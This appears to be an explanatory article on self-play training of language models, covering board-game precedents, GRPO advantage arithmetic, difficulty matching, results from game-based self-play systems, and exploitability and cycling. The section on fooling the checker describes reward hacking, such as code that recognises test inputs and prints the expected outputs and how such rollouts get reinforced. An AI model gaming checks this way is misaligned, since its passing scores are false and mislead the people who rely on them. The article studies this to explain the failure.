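# Self-play training of language models: when it improves reasoning and when it rewards exploitation

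## How self-play training works

In self-play training, a model's opponents or tasks come from the model itself or from copies of it. For example, a program can learn backgammon by playing both sides, and a language model can write a programming problem, attempt it, and learn from whether its answer was right. Because the model supplies its own opponents or tasks, they can get harder as it improves. Game programs have used self-play since Arthur Samuel's draughts player of the 1950s, but most experiments with large language models date from 2025 and 2026.

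Researchers are interested in self-play mainly because other training material is limited. Language models learn first from text that people have written, and *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes good human text as a finite resource. It argues that further progress is limited by the supply of interactive tasks whose results a program can verify, and reports that large laboratories have weighed budgets above $1 billion a year for building them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about problems with known answers, which experts have to write and check. The cost of experts is already a concern, and the paper warns that the effort may soon become unsustainable. It adds that problems written by people might have little to teach a hypothetical future system that had overtaken them.

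### The idea in board games

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, is a simple example of self-play. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes it as a neural network that takes a board position as input and estimates how the game will end. The program plays both sides. On each turn, it scores the position that each legal move would lead to and picks the best one for the side whose turn it is. After every move, training adjusts the network so that its estimate for one position comes closer to its estimate for the next. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

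Tesauro's backgammon network, TD-Gammon, started from random weights, and some of its first games against itself ran to several thousand moves, where a game between people takes 50 or 60. But after 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position and no built-in knowledge of good play was about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. The better-known versions also used features that Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon. One of them, version 2.1, finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie over 40 games.

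In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, only the rules of the game and no hand-made features. Its network proposes moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulated continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's moves more closely and predict the game's result more accurately, so the next search starts from a better network. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

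The same team trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within its first day of training.

In games such as Go and backgammon, an opponent that improves with the learner supplies both training data and a suitable level of difficulty. Every game produces a fresh set of positions with a known result. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe small gains in each round that raise the quality of the next round's games. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls this a "perfect curriculum", because an opponent of comparable strength is the right challenge for a player of any strength. The rules of these games also determine the winner without error or extra work. Most uses of language have no such rules, and much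 of the work on language models is an attempt to find a replacement for them.

### Two forms for language models

In symmetric self-play, copies of one model play the same game against each other. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses a single set of weights for both players in tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. These games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The prompt begins by specifying which player the model is.

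In asymmetric self-play, a proposer (also called a Challenger or a Conjecturer) writes tasks and a solver attempts them. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces this arrangement to experiments from 2017 and 2018 in which one agent set navigation and control goals for another. With language models, the two roles may share one set of weights, as in Absolute Zero, or start as two copies of one model and train separately, as in Bailey and colleagues' work.

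Forms of self-play differ in how they match difficulty to the model's ability. A model that plays against a copy of itself faces an equally strong opponent. When a proposer writes problems for a solver, the problems may be too easy or too hard, so the proposer needs its own reward for getting the difficulty right. Most systems compute that reward from the solver's pass rate, the share of its attempts at a task that are correct.

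The first self-play methods for language models appeared in 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. SPIN, by Chen and colleagues, trained a model to distinguish its earlier version's answers from those in a human-written dataset and to favour the human ones, so it could learn nothing more once the two looked alike. In self-rewarding language models, by Yuan and colleagues, the model graded its own responses and then trained on the grades. SPAG, by Cheng and colleagues, had copies of a model play Adversarial Taboo, in which one player tries to make the other say a secret word. In the SPIRAL paper, Liu and colleagues group SPIN and self-rewarding models with work on alignment, which aims to make a model's answers fit what people want. They also note that SPAG used only one game and trained offline, on games collected before the update. From 2025 on, systems in which the model plays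 games or writes problems continuously while it trains replaced these methods, starting from little or no human data.

### The training loop

Both forms run the same loop:

1. The game sets up a starting position, or the proposer writes a problem. For written problems a validity gate, a filter that decides which proposals the training may use, throws out those that are malformed or that have no definite answer.
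2. The model makes several complete attempts. Each attempt is a rollout, whether it is one solution to one problem or a whole game from first move to last.
3. A checker decides whether each rollout succeeded. In a game the rules do this. For problems it may be a program that runs the code, a proof checker, a vote among the model's own answers, or another model.
4. The verdicts become rewards, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong, or +1 and −1 for a win and a loss. The proposer receives its reward at this point too.
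5. An update changes the weights so that rollouts like the better ones become more likely, and the loop starts again with the changed model.

Bailey and colleagues ran this kind of loop on 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a formal language whose compiler can verify proofs. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related, simpler statement. The solver made eight attempts at every original theorem and every new statement, the compiler accepted or rejected each proof, and both models were then updated. No human grades the output while such a loop runs, which makes long runs practical but also means that no one is there to notice when the checker is wrong.

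Steps 3 to 5 make up reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard way to train reasoning models on problems that people have prepared. Zhao and colleagues contrast it with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates a worked solution. RLVR needs only the question and the correct answer. The model writes its own reasoning, and a program compares its final answer with the correct one. Self-play uses the same procedure but gets its questions from a different source.

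### From rewards to an update

How much a reward of 1 should count depends on how often the model already solves the problem. A right answer is worth reinforcing if the model nearly always fails the problem, but it provides no new information if the model always solves it. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how well the model will do. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. *OR Else* (2026) traces GRPO from DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that introduced it, to its use at larger scale in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

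The comparison produces a number for each rollout, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the solver makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two right responses more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. (The figure of 0.433 comes from dividing by 8 inside the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by 7, the other common convention, gives 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.)

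A clipping rule in the update removes the incentive to change any token's probability much in a single step. The standard version of the update also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, explains that every token in a response receives the same advantage. So if a response reaches the right answer through a bad argument, the update reinforces both.

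The table gives the same calculation for other results out of 8.

| Right attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

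The top and bottom rows matter most. If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the checker's verdicts despite the computation used for eight attempts. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

A group of attempts at a problem gives no signal if all of them pass or all of them fail, which is common when the problem is much too easy or too hard for the solver. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the solver's pass rate on the problem and G is the number of attempts. With 8 attempts and a pass rate of 50 per cent, fewer than 1 group in 100 gives no signal. This rises to about 43 groups in 100 at a pass rate of 10 per cent, 66 at 5 per cent, and 92 at 1 per cent. Pass rates of 90, 95 and 99 per cent give the same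 three figures, respectively.

### Why the difficulty has to match

Groups that carry a signal do not all carry the same amount. If the reward is 1 with probability p, the pass rate, and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p). *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this variance to measure how much a model can learn from a prompt. The variance is zero at a pass rate of 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when the pass rate is one half. At a pass rate of 0.25 it is still 0.1875, three quarters of the maximum, but at 0.05 it is only 0.0475. A task's pass rate therefore does not have to be exactly one half, but it has to stay away from 0 and 1.

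A model learns from a group of attempts at a task by contrasting right attempts with wrong ones. In a group of eight, 4 right and 4 wrong attempts make 16 such pairs, 2 and 6 make 12, and 1 and 7 make only 7. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) lists this count with four other measures of the learning signal, including the entropy of the reward and the chance that a group contains both right and wrong attempts. All five peak at a pass rate of one half. The paper limits this claim to how much a model learns from a task during training, since a finished model should solve more than half of its tasks.

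GRPO offsets this slightly because it divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages on problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. The same textbook lists this as a bias of the method. In the table, a single right answer out of 8 gets an advantage of +2.65. The average size of the advantages across the group is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. This still peaks at a pass rate of one half, where it equals 1. When one attempt in 8 is right, it is 0.66, or 66 per cent of the peak, compared with 44 per cent without the division.

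These results concern simplified models of training, and Goldilocks RL presents its analysis only as an intuition. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies how fast the probability of bad answers falls under GRPO and also finds the fastest progress near a pass rate of one half. If the checker errs more often in one direction than the other, the best pass rate shifts but stays in the middle range. The pass rate p measures only how much the rewards differ, so no formula in p can show whether the difference has anything to do with skill. For example, a model guessing coin tosses will have a pass rate of one half and the highest possible variance, but it has nothing to learn.

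A fixed set of problems becomes less well matched to the model's ability as training continues. A problem that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts today may be solved every time after some weeks of training, and it then contributes nothing further. Problems that no attempt solves also contribute nothing until some other source of progress brings them within reach. Self-play is meant to keep the pass rate in the useful range. When two copies of a model play a zero-sum game without draws, the win rate averaged over the two seats is one half, whatever the model's strength. The averages for each seat can still differ, since moving first is an advantage in games such as tic-tac-toe, so SPIRAL compares each result with a running average for that seat in that game. In the asymmetric form, the proposer has to produce problems in the useful range, which it can fail to do.

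### Beating the opponent and fooling the checker

A model's reward can rise without the model getting better at what its trainers wanted. This can happen when the model exploits a weak opponent's habits. If a poker opponent folds to every large bet, a model that trains against it will learn to bet large on any hand. This strategy wins within the rules, but it fails against a player who calls. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to train against a copy of the model that is updated during training instead of a fixed opponent.

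When the opponent is a live copy, its habits change during training, but the player can still learn to exploit them. Tesauro warned in 1995 that in a game without dice, self-play could settle into a narrow set of positions and a "horrible strategy" that works only against itself. Others had already found such failures in draughts and Go, and he credited backgammon's dice with pushing his program into positions it would not have chosen. Players can also cycle through strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors, which *MAESTRO* (2023) attributes to agents forgetting how to play against earlier versions of themselves. The team behind a StarCraft program that reached grandmaster level used exploitation to improve it. According to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), the program's training league included agents whose only job was to find weaknesses in the main agent, which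 then had to learn to fix them.

The other way is to fool the checker. If the tests for a programming task try only three inputs, a program that recognises those inputs and prints the expected outputs will pass without solving the task. If a vote among the model's own answers decides what is correct, a mistake the model makes consistently will count as correct. Gaining reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose is called reward hacking, and both the proposer and the solver can do it. Bailey and colleagues blame reward hacking for the tendency of self-play on language models to level off, because over a long run a proposer that earns its reward from the pass rate alone drifts towards needlessly complicated problems that do not help the solver.

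The two failures need different fixes. A model that exploits an opponent has a correct score, since it did win those games, and the trainers can learn more by testing it against other opponents. If a model fools a checker, its score is false whoever the opponent is, so someone has to fix the checker or test the model with a different one. In the example of 8 attempts, suppose the two that passed were programs that printed the expected outputs, and the other six were honest attempts that failed. The two false solutions still get +1.73 each and the six honest ones get −0.58, so the next version of the model is more likely to cheat.

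## Training on games against a copy of the model

In tic-tac-toe or a simple card game, the rules decide who won, so a model has little chance of earning reward by fooling the checker. Such games are therefore a good way to test what training against a copy of itself does for a language model. In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues trained several models on three small games and then tested them on unrelated mathematics and science questions. Scores rose by about ten points for two of the models. It is harder to tell how much of that rise came from self-play, but later experiments with more games help answer this.

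### One model in both seats

The three games call for different skills. In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board. Kuhn Poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player holds one card, the third stays hidden, and the players check, bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. Each player values these goods differently and tries to increase the value of its own holdings.

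A training game runs as follows:

1. The program picks one of the three games and sets up the starting position.
2. The model receives a text description of the position and of its role. It writes out its reasoning, then a move.
3. The program carries out the move and sends the new position to the same model, now in the other player's role.
4. At the end of the game the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. No move earns anything before that.
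5. The update makes what the winner wrote more likely and what the loser wrote less likely.

The last step is crude because it gives all of a player's moves the same credit, as GRPO does with the tokens in a response. A blunder that loses the game therefore also counts against the good moves before it. The method relies on good moves appearing more often in wins than in losses over many games. Training a model with 4 billion parameters for 400 steps of 128 samples each took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors.

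### A separate baseline for each seat

SPIRAL has no group of attempts to compare, as GRPO does, so it uses the running average for each seat (first or second player) in each game as its baseline:

new baseline = 0.95 × old baseline + 0.05 × result

advantage = result − baseline

Suppose the first player wins 60 per cent of games and loses 40 per cent. Its expected result is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2. Once its baseline reaches this value, a win counts as +0.8 and a loss as −1.2. The second player's expected result is −0.2, so its wins get more credit than the first player's, at +1.2, and its losses count as −0.8.

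Subtracting a single baseline averaged over both seats would leave every reward unchanged, because the two players' results in a zero-sum game always average zero. A seat's advantage can also shift during training. In SPIRAL, the first player's share of wins rose from 42.7 per cent at the start to 62.4 per cent at the end.

Without the baselines, the model's reasoning traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it wrote little more than its move, such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and date it variously to 100, 150 and 200 steps into training. With the baselines, traces stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

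They blame the collapse on noise in the updates, which the baselines reduce. In the example above, though, the baselines lower the average squared advantage only from 1 to 0.96, which seems too little to explain a complete failure. Some seats in some games may have been far more lopsided than the overall average.

### Scores outside the games

Liu and colleagues used eight benchmarks to test for transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those in training. Six of the benchmarks cover mathematics, one covers graduate-level science and one covers a broad range of subjects. The table gives the average over all eight. The "imitation" column is for models that learned by copying game records instead of playing.

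| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

The result for the smallest model was repeatable across three runs with different random seeds, which averaged 44.5 ± 0.5. In other runs, the smaller models instead learned to copy 25,000 winning game records from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that had played the same games against itself. This imitation raised the 4B model's score by 5.7 points, compared with 10.5 from self-play, and the 8B model's by 6.6, compared with 10.1. So half or more of the gain on these two models may not require the model to play against itself.

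Imitation needs a stronger model to copy, and the records contain that model's reasoning as well as its moves. Adding more records did not help, and the 4B model scored 39.7 after training on 52,000 of them. The gain from imitation also varies between models. Octothinker gained only 1.2 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's output, lost 2.1.

Self-play gains were much smaller on models that had already been trained to follow instructions. The first three models in the table are base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had this training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has had it, and gained only 2 points. Its starting score was 23.9, so a ceiling on the benchmarks cannot explain the small gain. An instruction-tuned version of the 4B Qwen model gained about 1 point.

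Ordinary RLVR on mathematics problems with known answers raised the 4B base model's score to 46.0, slightly above the 44.5 from games. Training on mathematics and then on games gave about 48. Games alone did almost as well as mathematics alone, even though the benchmarks are mostly mathematics. Either the games teach something general, or this base model improves under many kinds of training. The second possibility is a concern for much work on Qwen models.

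### What the games might be teaching

Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to three habits: working through cases, calculating expected values and recognising patterns. For example, a poker player holding the jack and facing a bet can work out that calling will cost two chips and folding only one. To measure these habits, they had GPT-4.1 look for them in 290 poker games, with a focus on wins, and in 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. Late in training the counts were:

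| Habit | Share of games | Share of mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |
| Expected value calculation | 78% | 28% |

These figures are weak evidence for the explanation. They show that a habit is common in both domains, but models split mathematics problems into cases whether or not they have played poker. GPT-4.1 was also asked which patterns appear in both domains and told that these "show transfer", which presupposes the conclusion. A better test would count the same habits in a model that had trained for as long on something other than games.

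Part of the gain may come simply from learning to make legal, readable moves. Before training, the 4B base model played worse than chance in two of the three games. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games and 21.5 per cent of its Kuhn Poker games, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5 and 31.3 per cent. The model's games against itself lasted 1.69 moves on average before training and 9.55 by the end. Nobody can win at tic-tac-toe in fewer than five moves, so many of the early games presumably ended at once on an illegal or unreadable move.

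So the model had learned, among other things, to follow instructions and answer in the required form, which would help on any benchmark. An instruction-tuned model with no game training did almost as well against Gemini over six games, winning 57.6 per cent compared with 59.5 per cent for the SPIRAL model. But better formatting cannot explain all of the improvement, because the self-play model won 36.1 per cent on average on larger versions of the games, such as tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board, while the imitation model won only 18.4 per cent. The gap was much smaller on the original versions, where they won 47.1 and 39.1 per cent.

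Liu and colleagues also trained a specialist on each game, and report that each specialist does best at an unfamiliar game that needs similar skills. Their most striking case is Pig Dice, where a player keeps rolling to collect points but loses the turn's points after rolling a 1. In matches among the specialists, the poker specialist won 91.7 per cent and the negotiation specialist 1.1 per cent, but against Gemini all three won between 97 and 99 per cent. At Snake, which was supposed to suit the tic-tac-toe specialist, all three finished within two points of one another against Gemini.

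The model trained on all three games won 59.5 per cent of its games against Gemini, compared with 52.9 per cent for the best specialist. Most of this lead comes from the three training games, which make up half of the test, and no specialist had trained on all three. On the three unfamiliar games, the multi-game model averaged 71.8 per cent, and the specialists averaged between 68.5 and 69.4 per cent.

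### Stronger play with little change elsewhere

A model can also become much better at games without improving on other tests. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on six games, including Connect Four, Nim and Liar's Dice. Their method scores individual moves, which avoids rewarding a blunder just because the player went on to win. The model plays many games against itself, and the method finds the games in which a move was made in a given position. The move's score is the share of those games won by the player who made it. If a move is made 40 times in one position and the player wins 26 of those games, its score is 0.65. The model first learns to copy moves that score above 0.5, then learns in a second stage to prefer them to the others.

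The model's average win rate against four opponents rose from 32.2 to 50.1 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent when it was trained to copy every move from the games it had won. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 28.4 to 54.8 per cent. It still won only 10.6 per cent of games against a search program that simulated up to 1,000 continuations before each move, and none in Connect Four or Nim.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the practice opponent, from a player making random moves to search programs of increasing strength. Training against a copy gave the best results, with the widest range of moves and the most even balance of good and bad ones. The strongest search program beat the untrained model so often that the data contained few good moves. This fits the earlier calculation that a model learns most when it succeeds about half the time. Resampling the data from a search opponent to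 match the numbers of good and bad moves in self-play made results worse, since duplicates add no variety.

Performance changed little outside the training games. On three unfamiliar games against a random player, the average win rate rose from 65 to 73 per cent, but all of this gain came from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the rate rose from 37 to 60 per cent. A four-point gain at Pig cancelled a four-point loss in a blind auction. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 70.54 to 70.65. This agrees with the small gains that SPIRAL brought to instruction-tuned models, although MMLU is not a sensitive test of reasoning. Repeating the process helped only until the third round, when the win rate slipped.

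### Games written by a language model

Three hand-written games offer limited variety, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write new ones. One model describes a game, and another writes the code specific to it, such as the code that determines which moves are legal and who has won. The rest of the code is fixed and deals the cards, hides each player's private information and assigns the rewards, so a faulty game cannot reward both players at once. Every game follows one of three templates taken from the SPIRAL games: placing marks on a grid, betting on cards, or trading resources.

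Automatic tests then replay each game from fixed random seeds to check that it ends, keeps hidden information hidden and allows sensible play. A model from a different family also writes its own version of the game from the same description, and the two programs must agree on the result of every replay. To check these tests, Li and colleagues planted 30 faults in the three original games, and all were caught. Only the comparison with the second program caught the swapping of winner and loser throughout a game. A game with this fault runs normally and its rewards still add up to zero, but it would train a model to lose.

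This process added 26 games to the original three. Changes to rules, board sizes and notation expanded the collection to 336 variants, but 173 of these differ only in how the text presents the position.

So many variants cause trouble for SPIRAL's baselines. With one running average for each seat in each variant, there are 672 of them, and training visits most only a few times. At SPIRAL's rate of 5 per cent per game, a baseline that starts at zero covers only 23 per cent of the distance to its true value in five games. GameSmith replaces these averages with a method called CRAB:

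baseline = (n × batch average + κ × prior) ÷ (n + κ)

Here n is the number of other games in the current batch with the same rules, size and seat, and the batch average is their average result. The prior is a prediction of the result from the rules, size and seat, based on all earlier batches, and κ sets the prior's weight. In the main runs κ is 4 and the model plays each sampled variant five times, so n is normally 4 and the batch average and the prior have equal weight. If the other four games were three wins and a loss, an average of +0.5, and the prior is +0.1, the baseline is +0.3, so a win counts as +0.7 and a loss as −1.3. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how favourable each position already was, so a player gets less credit for winning from a position that was nearly won.

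The model first learns to imitate records of Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, a step called distillation, and then trains by playing against a copy of itself. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

| Model | Before training | Distilled, GameSmith games | Then self-play with CRAB | Or self-play with SPIRAL baselines | Distilled, SPIRAL games | Then self-play with SPIRAL baselines |
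|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 47.3 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Most of the improvement came from distillation, which accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points that the 4B model gained. Self-play with CRAB added between 0.3 and 2.8 points across the four models. SPIRAL's imitation runs had suggested that much of the benefit of games comes from training on a stronger model's reasoning about them, and these results strengthen that suspicion. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from the records and kept only the moves, the 4B model's score fell from 45.5 to 28.8.

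The records can also come from problems other than games. Trained on the same teacher's solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems, the 4B model scored 60.8, compared with 62.5 when trained on the generated games. Mistral-Nemo scored higher with these solutions (53.7) than with games (47.9). The games' main practical advantage is that they need no answer key, while the other problems came from eight labelled datasets.

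Compared with training on the SPIRAL games, training on the generated games helped the 4B model most in mathematics, by 6.1 points, and slightly lowered its logic and spatial scores. Li and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rules of the new betting and trading games, which require sums, remainders and other arithmetic. If they are right, part of the transfer to mathematics comes from practice at calculation, which is less surprising than learning mathematics from pure strategy.

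### Learning from a search program's games

Self-play can also happen entirely outside the language model. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained programs descended from AlphaGo Zero on four board games, one program per game. Each program played against itself and ran 50 simulations before each move. The researchers recorded the chosen move, the main alternative, a likely reply and an estimate of who was ahead. They replayed the records to check them, then turned them into written explanations for a language model to learn from.

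In the more successful version of the training, the language model writes its own answer to a position. A frozen teacher model, which also sees the expert's explanation, assigns probabilities to each next token, and the update moves the language model's probabilities towards the teacher's. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, compared with 30.3 from directly copying the explanations. Its win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 15 to 45 per cent, though both figures are multiples of 5, which suggests a small number of games.

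Most of the mathematics gain did not depend on expert play. In a control experiment, Molfetta and colleagues kept the training method but took the moves and explanations from a simple rule-based program that does no search. The model still reached 33.9, a gain of 9.8 points compared with 12.5 from expert play. Other models gained much less from the search records. Qwen3-8B went from 48.3 to 51.4 with its reasoning mode off and from 74.9 to 75.0 with it on, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5 to 19.2.

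### Whether more games bring more transfer

SPIRAL found that training on more games improved reasoning in some cases but not others. On the eight reasoning benchmarks, the 4B model scored 41.3 after training on tic-tac-toe alone, 43.4 after Kuhn Poker and 40.0 after negotiation. Tic-tac-toe and poker together gave 41.3, which is worse than poker alone. All three games gave the best score, 44.5, but this was only 1.1 points higher than poker alone.

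GameSmith tested a wider range of games. Distillation from 4 families of games gave an average score of 59.1, and distillation from 23 gave 63.5, with the number of game records held constant. The largest gain came between 4 and 8 families. Extra records of the same games stopped helping after about 1,000, so variety mattered more than volume. But the main run with all 29 families scored 62.5, so differences of a point between such runs may be noise. Molfetta and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained on 50 environments (five games and nine rule changes to each), with the mathematics average rising from 36.6 to 39.2.

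In both of these experiments, the language model learned from other players' games. In self-play, the effect of adding more games depends on the baseline. With SPIRAL's baselines, self-play on the three original games added 1.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points to the four distilled models' scores. On GameSmith's larger collection, the same method raised the two Qwen models' scores by 0.2 and 1.7 points and lowered the other two by 0.6 and 0.2, so three of the four models did worse than with the original games. Training was also unstable, and scores peaked early, then fell well below their starting point for most of the run. With CRAB, all four models improved, by 2.4, 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points.

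## Exploiting an opponent instead of getting stronger

A rising win rate against one opponent may come from exploiting that opponent's habits rather than from better play. In Go, for example, a program that loses to amateurs has won 97 per cent of its games against one of the strongest programs in the world.

### What a win rate proves

Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors chooses rock 60 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 20 per cent each. A win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Against a copy of itself, this player wins 28 per cent of rounds, loses 28 per cent and draws the rest, so it breaks even. Against someone who always plays paper, it loses with rock and wins only with scissors, for an average of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 a round. Games against a copy cannot reveal this weakness, because every player breaks even against its copy.

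A strategy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent can win against it than against perfect play. Perfect play in rock, paper, scissors gives both players zero, so the rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 0.4. A player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

A player with low exploitability can still win little against a weak opponent. The evenly mixed player only breaks even against the rock-heavy one, while constant paper wins an average of 0.4 a round. But constant paper has an exploitability of 1, since constant scissors beats it every time. Poker players face the same trade-off. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains partly against deliberately flawed opponents, so that it learns to win more from weak players than perfectly safe play would.

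In large games nobody can calculate the best possible opponent, so researchers train a strong one instead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, by freezing versions of it and training separate programs to beat each one. These opponents won about 1.0 units a round against a version with 10,000 steps of self-play, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions. These figures are lower limits on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more.

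### Going round in circles

Training only against the latest opponent can make a player more exploitable. The best reply to the rock-heavy player is to always play paper. The best reply to that is to always play scissors, then always rock, then always paper again. From scissors onwards, each version beats the previous one in every round, yet the fourth reply is the same as the first, and exploitability has risen from 0.4 to 1. Real training changes the strategy in smaller steps, but AlphaExploitem's poker agent also cycles through different strategies as it trains.

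In two-player zero-sum games, principled self-play algorithms converge to a minimax equilibrium, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). In a balanced game, a player at this equilibrium will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With enough computation and memory, self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind.

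The guarantee does not cover the simple chase described above, which is not "principled". It also concerns where training ends up, so it does not show how close an actual run has come to that point. It does not cover games in which players gain by cooperating.

### Past versions, populations and leagues

The usual remedy for cycling is to train against more than one opponent. Fictitious self-play picks each opponent at random from all earlier versions. Suppose each new player of rock, paper, scissors is the best reply to the mix of all earlier ones, starting with the rock-heavy player. As a mixture, the first ten versions play rock 36 per cent of the time, paper 42 per cent and scissors 22 per cent, and even the best opponent wins an average of only 0.14 points a round against them. But each version after the first plays only one option, so the newest version alone lacks this protection.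 *VGC-Bench* (2025) applies fictitious self-play to competitive Pokémon but still uses the last version as its finished player.

Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) weights the earlier versions according to their results against each other. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the weights as the equilibrium of a table of these results. The next version trains against opponents drawn with these weights, then joins the pool. In the example, the pool soon contains the rock-heavy player, constant paper and constant scissors. Their equilibrium weights are 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9. This mixture plays each option exactly one third of the time, so no opponent can beat it on average.

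PSRO does less well when training finds only an approximate best response, or when nearly all the weight falls on one opponent. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a language model to write the players as programs, and warns that a program written to beat a single opponent may be brittle against the rest of the pool.

The StarCraft program used league training, which has two kinds of agents that look for weaknesses. Main exploiters target only the main agents, and league exploiters target the whole population. The main agents train against themselves and all earlier players. All these methods require trainers to store and run extra models, which is more of a burden with large language models than with small game networks.

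### Fixed opponents in SPIRAL

SPIRAL uses no population. Liu and colleagues compared its self-play with training against three fixed opponents: a player making random moves, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. They report these win rates for two of the runs:

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against its version 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
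| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues take the rise in win rate against Gemini from 0 to 62.5 per cent as a sign of exploitation, but the model could also have been getting better at the games. The three Gemini figures are all multiples of 12.5, so they may come from a small number of games.

The self-play figures are just as ambiguous. Suppose that throughout 384 steps of training, a model beats its version from 16 steps earlier 51.5 per cent of the time. If the gains add up, with the odds of winning multiplying over the 24 intervals, the final model would beat the original about 81 per cent of the time. But it might be no better than the original if it is cycling through strategies that each beat the one before.

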